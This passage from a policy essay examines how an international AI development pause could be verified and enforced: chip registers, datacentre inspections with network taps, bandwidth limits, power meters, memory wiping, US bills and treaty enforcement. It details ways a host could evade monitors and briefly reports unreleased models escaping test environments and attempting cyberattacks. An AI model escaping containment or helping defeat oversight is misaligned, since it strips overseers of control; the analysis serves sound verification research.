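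A register of chip locations also doesn't show who is using the chips remotely from another country. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Tim Scott raised reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives estimates of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the compute Chinese companies could be renting this way. To close the gap, cloud companies would have to record who their customers are, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends.

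### Why a hidden stock becomes more dangerous

Hidden chips don't get faster, but better algorithms let them do more. Suppose a covert project has 1.5 percent of the world's chips on the day a deal begins. The time until it can train whatever the entire stock could have trained on that day is

T = ln(1 / 0.015) / (s × g),

where g is the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and s is the share of that progress that reaches the project. If efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1.

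| Efficiency of algorithms | Share that reaches the project | Years to catch up with the original world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | All | 3.8 |
| Triples every year | Two thirds | 5.7 |
| Triples every two years | Two thirds | 11.5 |
| Triples every year | 14 percent | 27 |

The shares of two thirds for public research and 14 percent for sealed research are guesses by the AI Futures Project. The world's stock is only a point of comparison, since nobody knows how much compute an intelligence explosion takes. The covert project might make discoveries of its own, which would shorten these times. But its chips would wear out, and replacing them would risk exposure.

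Plan A's decade-long margin depends on regulators slowing algorithmic progress as well as on inspectors finding the chips. If research continued at its recent pace and stayed public, a covert project would catch up in under six years. This is one reason Plan A calls for progress to come from larger training runs, since a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a datacentre. The legal companies would stay far ahead of the covert project and could use their better models for defence.

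The MIRI agreement slows a hidden project differently, by banning much of the research the project could otherwise use. But legal developers could not advance past a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden project with 330,000 missing chips would be by far the most powerful AI project in the world. The MIRI agreement therefore requires finding a larger share of the chips than Plan A does, or being more certain of stopping whoever has the rest.

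Starting a register before any deal would help both plans, because inspectors would later have to find any chips that go unrecorded now. On Plan A's growth path, more than three quarters of the chips that will exist at the start of 2029 have not been made yet. The United States and its allies could record most of these as they leave the factory, and track each later sale, without waiting for China's agreement. They would still have to rely on the Chinese government for records of the chips that China makes itself.

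## Inspecting declared datacentres and laboratories

Inspectors can use a register to find the chips, but not to learn what the chips are computing. They can't learn that by walking through a server hall either, because a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. They would have to rely on instruments and records, and spend much of their time checking that nobody had tampered with them.

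*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training or undeclared datacentres. Researchers have since worked out some methods in enough detail to describe an inspection from start to finish, but nobody has yet carried one out between rival governments.

### How an inspection would go

The fullest public design is in a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It assumes that the host and the inspectors work for hostile governments with the best hackers in the world, and that each will cheat if it can do so undetected.

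The host first declares the site's chips, its network links and the models it will run. While the site operates, the host keeps a manifest, a log of what each group of chips was doing and when.

Inspectors check the chips against the register, trace the cables and install their own instruments. From then on, guards or cameras watch the outer fence, the instruments' cables, and everyone who enters or touches a machine. Sensors detect radio signals or sounds that could carry data out of the building. Inspectors also return at random times to examine the tamper-evident seals and the simpler components, such as the glass splitters that divide a light signal between two fibres. They never fully trust a chip the other side made, even after examining it. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that this sabotage is nearly impossible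 to detect even with an electron microscope.

A network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable, sits on every link into or out of the monitored chips. It turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code computed from the data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The host keeps the data, and if it later alters the data, the hashes will no longer match.

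The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, perhaps months later. For each one, the host must feed the original data into a small group of isolated computers on the site. These computers check that the data matches the hash, then rerun the declared model on the same question to see whether it gives the recorded answer. They also check that the model is on the approved list and that the customer's use of it was legal. If all the checks pass, the inspectors learn only that they passed.

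The host fails outright if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. If the second run gives a different answer, the host may have lied about which model it used or a machine may have malfunctioned, so inspectors would investigate. They would also investigate if results differed between the isolated computers that the host, the inspectors and a third party each supply.

Cankaya leaves a serious gap by not saying what an investigation would involve. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, so even an honest site can produce a mismatch. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a breach, the agreement soon collapses, but if they put them all down to malfunctions, a cheat always has an excuse. The two sides would need a trial period to learn how often honest sites produce errors. They would also have to agree in advance how much more the host must reveal each time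 the explanation for a mismatch is unsatisfactory.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors don't need to rerun everything. Suppose that a unit is one rack's work for one hour, and that a share p of all units break the rules. The chance that n random checks find at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of units break the rules, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). This chance hardly depends on the total number of units, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million units as for a hundred thousand.

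The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to be picked, that the picks are independent, and that a check always recognises a violation. The same 300 checks can do much worse:

| Situation | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| 1% of units break the rules | 95% |
| 0.1% of units break the rules | 26% |
| 1% break the rules, but a check recognises only one violation in ten | 26% |
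| The 1% are all in one of 100 halls, and inspectors check 100 units in each of three halls | 3% |
| The violations are on machines the inspectors don't know about | 0% |

Clustered violations are harder to detect only if inspectors also sample in clusters. If they draw individual units from the whole site, it doesn't matter if all the violations are in one hall. Network taps make this possible because an inspector can request a record from any rack and any hour without walking there. Concealment is harder to overcome than clustering. More checks help if each has some chance of detecting a disguised violation, but they cannot reveal work that was never recorded.

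Inspectors also have to make these checks before a prohibited training run finishes. In a datacentre with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent is 1,000 chips. At half their top speed with 8-bit numbers, those chips would reach the MIRI agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and its lower cap for retraining an existing model in 28 hours. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the run before it finished, inspectors would need about 25 checks a day for the larger run and more than 250 a day for the retraining run.

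The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If an honest unit fails a check one time in a hundred, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

### Checking that a datacentre only runs existing models

Under the MIRI agreement, most datacentres could continue to serve customers but could not train large new models. Inference-only verification is meant to confirm this, and it is easier than checking every rule about how people use AI. It relies on training and inference needing different amounts of communication between machines.

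Large training runs use many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. After every step, the copies exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, so at two bytes each a full set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each copy has to send about 134 gigabytes a second. When the same model answers questions, the copies don't need to exchange data. A rack of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs almost 100,000 times as much communication.

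A limit between those two figures would let the datacentre answer questions but would badly slow training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training moved 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions took about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, closer to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. Loading a model at the start exceeded the limit, so inspectors would have to allow for that.

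Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a method in which each machine trains alone for many steps before sharing its progress. Exchanging every 500 steps cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training because the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

But a cheat who knew the limit would spread those bursts out. Sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second takes about 28 hours, while the ordinary run needed about 83 minutes to send 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second. The limit would therefore make ordinary training about 2,000 times slower, but DiLoCo only about 20 times slower. Newer methods may do better. The developers of Covenant-72B compressed each update 146-fold and sent one every 30 steps. If that worked for a model with a trillion weights, and a rack could send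 10 megabytes a second, training would be only about ten times slower. Covenant-72B used just 20 copies, and nobody has published a test with the thousands that a frontier run would need. But even if it were slowed tenfold, a large datacentre could still do a lot of training, so bandwidth limits probably aren't enough on their own.

Reinforcement learning is a further problem for inspectors. A model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference, so a declared datacentre could run them while appearing to serve customers. A small hidden cluster could then use the results to improve the model. The improved weights would have to get back into the datacentre, but the update might be small if developers used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional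 ones.

Datacentres usually have one network for heavy traffic between racks and another for questions and answers. Plan A's supplement "Verification Plan" would physically remove the network between racks and limit the other. Inspectors would also periodically wipe each rack's memory and reload it with approved weights, and would rerun samples of the traffic.

To wipe a rack, inspectors fill its memory with random numbers and demand randomly chosen pieces back immediately. If the rack returns them correctly and fast enough, it had no room to keep anything else. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of racks would take tens of minutes and wiping the built-in storage drives would take hours. The first test by Amodo, an engineering firm, took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, which is enough to hide many copies of a large model. Keeping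 the storage drives outside the racks might solve most of this.

### Rerunning samples of the work

Rerunning an answer is the strongest check because it can show which model produced it. But the same model may not give the same answer twice. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and one different digit can eventually change a word. Software can force the same order every time, though Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that this reduces its speed by about 5 percent. Any later change to the software could also break the match, so hosts would have to retest after every update.

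An alternative is to accept small numerical differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes this for customers who want to check a cloud company's work. It uses hashes to show whether anyone altered the records, and a numerical tolerance to decide whether the calculation was right. The checks run inside a protected part of a processor, so whoever relies on them has to trust the processor's maker. A business might accept that, but Cankaya doesn't think rival governments would.

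Inspectors also need a way to recognise training, and researchers have proposed a test based on size. Output from ordinary use of a model should be reproducible from a fixed model, a small input and a small amount of computing. A million tokens of text take up only about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much data, and running it in small pieces would mean storing the half-trained model between them, which for Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 10 to 20 terabytes. If the test holds up, inspectors could rule out large training runs without reading the host's code.

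Checking that training is legal is much harder than confirming that no training is happening. For inference, the taps can surround a few hundred chips at a time, but for training they might have to surround the whole cluster or capture the very heavy traffic inside it. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest training runs end with different weights if they start from different random numbers, so it tests whether the record of a run looks like one that the declared procedure would produce. An inspector could instead record the starting point and repeat selected steps exactly, but *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact repetition is hard in software tuned for speed. It compares gradients and allows for normal variation.

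This matters more for Plan A, where inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden frontier training. Under the MIRI agreement, only the smaller approved runs would need such checks.

### Power meters and chip features

A meter on a datacentre's power cable gives inspectors evidence that the host can't easily falsify. During training, chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this cycle even when its speed changes. In simulations, the software recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

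The software wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest five-minute periods. A day has 288 of them, so a site would get about three false alarms a day unless inspectors judged longer stretches together. Kimpson and colleagues did this when they tested eight ways of hiding training. Drastically varying the amount of work in each step was the most effective, hiding up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1 percent of honest ones. In small experiments, training this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

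These are good results for a cheap instrument, but Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real datacentre. Their main tests also assume that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes on the power swings unchanged. A host with large batteries could smooth the swings, and many operators have a legitimate reason to do so because the swings strain the grid. Other work with a regular cycle can look like training. A meter therefore seems best suited to helping inspectors choose which records to request.

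Measurements closer to the chip can be more accurate, but a host can interfere with them more easily. A 2026 experiment cited by Kimpson and colleagues identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy using the chip's own power and activity counters. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest work when the operator disguised it.

Manufacturers could also build monitoring into the chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until tamper-resistant versions exist. Location checks are simpler and closer to deployment. Nvidia intends to require them from specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has given no start date. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, they might show that a chip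 had left Singapore for China, but not which building it was in or what it was being used for.

Rival governments would find it hard to trust any such feature because they would have to trust the engineers who designed it. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is why the MIRI design has each side check the results on its own computers.

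### Interviews, whistleblowers and research

Counting a laboratory's chips won't reveal banned research, because a few researchers could work out a better training method on a whiteboard and leave nothing for a network tap to record. The MIRI agreement relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to discover such work. Approved training runs may use only listed methods, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would also suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

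In a laboratory, inspectors could compare what researchers say with the experiments run on the company's computers. If a team has used a thousand chips for a month, somebody should be able to explain what it learned. Large experiments leave records that inspectors can check, but small ones and theoretical work may not. Plan A would make most research public, so inspectors could compare private interviews with published records, and any outsider could help with the checking. A government could still hide a team by keeping it out of both the interviews and the published records.

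Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument at a declared site would detect. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge number of documents and admitted to much more work on biological weapons than it had declared. But whistleblowers risk severe punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

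Besides a telephone line for complaints, an AI agreement would therefore need a way for staff to speak to inspectors without their employer knowing. Inspectors would have to interview enough people that being interviewed did not itself raise suspicion. Asylum for whistleblowers and their close relatives would also help. A government could promise all this and still punish people quietly, so the other side would probably learn most from those who had already left the country.

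### Which tools are ready

| Tool | What it can show | Main weakness | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site staff | Which chips, cables and people are present | Can't tell what a chip is computing | Available now |
| Seals and cameras | Whether someone opened or moved equipment | A skilled government may defeat them | In use for nuclear inspections |
| Bandwidth limits | Whether racks can exchange enough data for ordinary training | Methods that communicate less | Prototype on four chips |
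| Site power meters | Whether the load has the rhythm of training | Batteries and similar-looking work | Simulations |
| Memory wiping | Whether a rack holds undeclared data | Slow, and may miss storage drives | Early tests |
| Taps and rerunning | Whether a declared model gave a recorded answer | Exact repetition, and secrecy | Pilot on one rack |
| Chip features | Location, and perhaps the type of work | Rivals distrust each other's chips | Rough location checks announced; the rest in research |
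| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, research and intentions | Fear of punishment | Available now, but unpredictable |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about what datacentres compute. The team thought this would become possible with five years of serious effort, or perhaps fewer. In one scheme they describe, inspectors would install simple purpose-built devices in datacentres and send evidence to a shared datacentre that both sides had checked. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sounds more optimistic, saying that outsiders can verify the division of computing between training and inference "today or in the near future". The two reports are compatible if the host cooperates. Bandwidth software can measure the division now, but a host that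 controls the software can trivially fake the readings, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin say of their own prototype.

The prototypes of 2026 are much smaller than a working inspection system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned trial on live work at a government-funded research institute. An independent team would attack the system without showing Lucid its plans in advance, and would publish both failures and successes. This is the right kind of test, because a trial in which everyone behaved honestly would show little about whether the system can detect cheating. Interest is also growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on these methods in May, according to *AViD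 Workshop 2026* (2026).

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a US verification consortium. A consortium makes sense because no single organisation has everything the work requires. Datacentre companies have real traffic, chip designers know their own hardware, and government laboratories have experience with nuclear inspections. American companies could also test the tools on one another before the US government asked China to accept them. Chinese engineers would still need to build and attack their own versions, because the Chinese government would have no reason to trust equipment that only Americans had tested.

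An agreement is still possible with immature verification tools, but it would be more expensive. The blogger David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a halt to training today would probably mean switching datacentres off and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the datacentres reopen. Inspectors can confirm with some confidence that a building draws no power, but a government would have to be very frightened of AI to give up the services the building provides. By comparison, Cankaya wants monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the computers it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

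### Protecting secrets

Inspections become riskier for the host as inspectors learn more. Frontier datacentres contain model weights worth billions of dollars, new training methods and customers' private messages, and some also do military work. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the main political obstacle to several kinds of agreement.

Hashes solve part of the problem because the data never leaves the site. But a dishonest inspector could build a tap that leaked information in other ways, perhaps through tiny changes in the timing of its signals. A dishonest host could use similar methods to hide work from the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore requires a tap that neither side can abuse. In Cankaya's version, a glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors' tap sends,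 and the host recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The host's own equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the host passed on the right hashes.

The isolated computers that rerun the work are a greater risk, because they handle the actual data and some of them belong to the inspectors. If a hidden channel leaked 1,000 bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Weights are therefore much easier to protect than ideas. Plan A partly avoids this problem by publishing the ideas, while the MIRI agreement would need very strict isolation for any company that still had valuable methods.

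Cryptography may eventually replace those computers. With a zero-knowledge proof, a host can prove that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the model's weights. Small experiments suggest that proving one token takes more than a million times as much computing as producing it, but inspectors could choose a few tokens at random for the host to prove. A host that set aside 0.1 percent of its computing could prove about one token in a billion, and would probably be caught if it faked a few billion. Proofs for longer conversations take more computing, and mistakes in such systems have sometimes let people prove false statements, so governments couldn't rely on these proofs yet.

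Military AI is the hardest case. An agreement could exempt military datacentres, but a government could then hide a forbidden project in one. Harack and colleagues think that detailed rules for AI weapons could be verified only to a limited extent, even after five years of work. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If a government moved its large clusters out of its military bases, inspectors could see the clusters without seeing the bases.

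### What nuclear and chemical inspectors count

| | What inspectors count | An amount that matters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections | Uranium and plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | Aim to detect a loss of unirradiated plutonium within a month |
| Chemical inspections | Weapons, listed chemicals and the plants that make them | 1 tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, the most a country may hold | Access within five days of notice in a challenge inspection |
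| MIRI agreement | Chips and FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 H100s could reach it in under three hours |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its deadlines for detecting diverted nuclear material on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. Its goal for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, is one year. Inspectors may also discover that a plant has lost eight kilograms of plutonium by measuring its stock later. Counting chips would not show whether they had been used to train a forbidden model, because they would still be in their racks afterwards, so inspectors need a continuous record of what the chips did.

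Even careful accounting can miss what a government never declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was able to work on nuclear weapons at Tuwaitha, despite regular visits by IAEA inspectors, because their agreement limited them to the declared material there. The IAEA later gained wider rights of access in countries that accepted a new protocol. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors comparable rights from the start, including the right to enter undeclared rooms at a declared datacentre.

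Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. The host can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, switching off computer screens or letting inspectors choose a few rooms at random. This is a useful model for military datacentres, except that AI inspectors would need to examine the computers a host might want to switch off. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even when governments suspected one another of cheating. Routine random visits are more valuable than a right that countries hesitate to use, because no country has to accuse another for them to take place.

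The largest difference from chemical inspection is speed. Chemical inspectors can take five days to gain access, and in that time a large datacentre could finish dozens of training runs at the MIRI agreement's cap. Inspectors would need automatic alarms and a way to slow the host down while people checked whether an alarm was real. Bandwidth limits would help, although a skilled cheater could partly evade them. If they made training 20 times slower, a three-hour run would take two and a half days.

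## Enforcing the rules after a breach

After an alarm in a datacentre, somebody has to decide whether there was a breach, stop any dangerous work and penalise whoever was responsible. Regulators and courts can do this within one country. But no court can make the United States or China shut down a datacentre, so enforcing an agreement between them depends on steps they accept in advance and on what each is willing to do to the other after a breach.

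### Four American proposals

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, and Anthropic has circulated another. None of the four is law. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, as Targeted News Service reported. All three congressional proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

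| | Who evaluates | Who can block a model | What must be shown, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government, through the Commerce Department | That the model is dangerous, without binding federal standards to measure it against |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | The developer must win approval before release |
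| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | The model must meet government standards and not seem unacceptably dangerous to the Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The department must convince a judge of an imminent, catastrophic risk |

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and its developer wants to release it anyway. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator first and couldn't release the model while the regulator was undecided. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block the release. Officials could also block it under the FRONTIER Act, but they would have to decide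 case by case what counts as too dangerous, and the developer could probably dispute their decision more easily.

The SAFE AI Act also requires government staff to test models before a company uses them internally. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, mentions recent incidents in which powerful unreleased models escaped from test environments inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. A licence for public release would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

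Anthropic's draft bill would make a model much harder to block. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold for action as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

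The standard of proof can matter more than that threshold. Blocking a model for a while makes sense if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the delay averts a catastrophe, L the loss from the catastrophe and C the cost of the delay. If a two-month delay cost $2 billion and a catastrophe $1 trillion, the delay would be worth it whenever p was above 0.2 percent. A judge who applied the usual civil standard, more likely than not, would require 50 percent. Honest test results for a new kind of danger will rarely support a figure like that.

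Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, because an export directive in June led it to switch off two models for every customer. Hashim sees the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. American free-speech law also requires prompt court review when officials hold back a publication. A reasonable compromise would let officials halt a release immediately for a couple of weeks, then require them to persuade a court, which would weigh the harms on both sides, if they wanted longer. The halt has to come before the court's review because a judge can order a company to switch off a hosted model but can't recall published weights.

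Another weakness of Anthropic's draft is the evaluators' incentives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included standards and licensing for evaluators. Government evaluators would have no clients to please, but the Commerce Department would have to recruit people who can earn far more at AI companies.

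State law could back up federal rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation. The three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft would override several, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, the company's head of federal affairs called the draft's wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

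Liability makes a developer pay for harm that a blocking order did not prevent. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a hospital attacked by an escaped AI agent would have to prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. If the SAFE AI Act imposes strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was, the hospital would only have to prove that the model carried out the attack and how much damage it caused. Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable rule in the MONITOR or FRONTIER Acts, and Hashim describes none in Anthropic's draft, so victims would presumably rely on existing law. Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it owns, which is the usual argument for bonds or compulsory insurance.

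Of the four proposals, only the SAFE AI Act could enforce anything like the limits in the MIRI agreement or Plan A. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what goes into developing new models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect permit a ban on fully automated AI research. Apart from an emergency power to halt models, most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which would be June 2028 if Congress had passed the bill the day the draft came out. The bill has one Republican backer, Maloy. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined Trahan's revision.

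### From suspicion to force under the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement leaves companies and researchers to their own governments, each of which would need an agency with penalties severe enough to deter banned research. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence. When one government suspects another, the case can go through four steps:

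- The suspicious government notifies the other one, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
- If the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the accused country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. A country faces at most 20 of these inspections a year.
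- If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.
- As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

At least six days could therefore pass between a complaint and the first look inside a building, plus the time the Council takes to decide. That is quick for diplomacy, since the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days just to answer a question. But in six days, 100,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed could do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times the agreement's cap.

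The response can be faster at a declared datacentre. If inspectors can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the agreement requires the owner to power them down. A six-day wait also matters little for a hidden cluster of a few dozen chips, which would need months to reach the cap. The dangerous case is a large undeclared site, which the draft relies on intelligence agencies to notice before training starts.

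A more serious weakness is that the Council, whose first members are the United States and China, acts only by consensus. Either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Both also have vetoes at the UN Security Council, so an appeal there would fail in the same way. As drafted, the middle steps would work against every country except these two, which are the most able to build a superintelligence.

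Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which handles this better. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The MIRI agreement could similarly let an inspection proceed unless both governments opposed it. Each government might dislike being unable to block inspections of its own sites, but one that insisted on a veto would reveal a good deal about its intentions to its rival.

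The draft puts several conditions on a member's use of force. The member needs credible evidence of prohibited work, must normally have tried sanctions, asset freezes or visa bans first, and must keep its action proportionate. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards, though a Council member that used force could veto any criticism of itself.

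The legal basis for using force is weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. Members could agree among themselves not to object, but that agreement wouldn't bind a country that never signed. The practical record is better, at least against weaker states. Scher and colleagues point to the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it will work. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to strike back with. Force between the United States and China would be far more dangerous, so Plan A arranges in advance for each to be able to destroy the other's datacentres.

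### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the US paused, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the US and China paused. They want nearly every country to join a US-Chinese deal, and expect most to do so once the two powers are committed.

The main inducement is access to hardware, since members could make, buy and use AI chips under supervision but would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. People in non-member countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet, but members could withdraw that access, along with access to AI models. Economic sanctions could follow. A non-member could also face Protective Actions if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Members would be encouraged, but not required,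 to spy on such projects.

Cutting off a country's chip supply works slowly. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country that couldn't replace them would eventually lose most of its computing power. But if it already had 100,000 H100s, it could exceed the training cap in an afternoon. The embargo would be better at stopping countries from building large datacentres later than at restraining those that had stockpiled chips before the agreement began.

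The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers well below what it would otherwise have been, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has lived with those failures, but MIRI thinks it could not survive even one misaligned superintelligence. That is why the agreement claims authority over countries that never accepted it, which people who think the risk is smaller will find hard to justify.

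### Trade pressure on China

None of this would work without China. Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, argue that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal would leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The most obvious things to restrict would be AI chips, the machines that make them and the foreign datacentres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

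China would compare any deal with continuing to race, and throttling its compute makes racing less attractive. The AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion sixfold. If the same relationship held for ordinary AI research, halving China's compute would slow its progress by a factor of about 1.7 (6^0.3 ≈ 1.7). Each year, China would fall roughly five months further behind where it would have been without the cut.

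That is a serious threat if Washington can carry it out, but chip smuggling and rented computing have already weakened the existing controls. China may also value American chips less than it did. When the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in July 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. China can also retaliate, as it did in April 2025 when it answered new American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on. The two governments agreed to a truce the next month.

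A threat also works only if the other side believes it can avoid the penalty by complying. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect new restrictions whether they signed or not. An offer to lift existing controls on chips that inspectors could monitor might persuade them more than a threat to add new ones. China's fear of permanent second place is strongest under a deal in which both countries slow down from where they are. A common ceiling, as in Plan A, would let China catch up, though the United States might still own far more chips.

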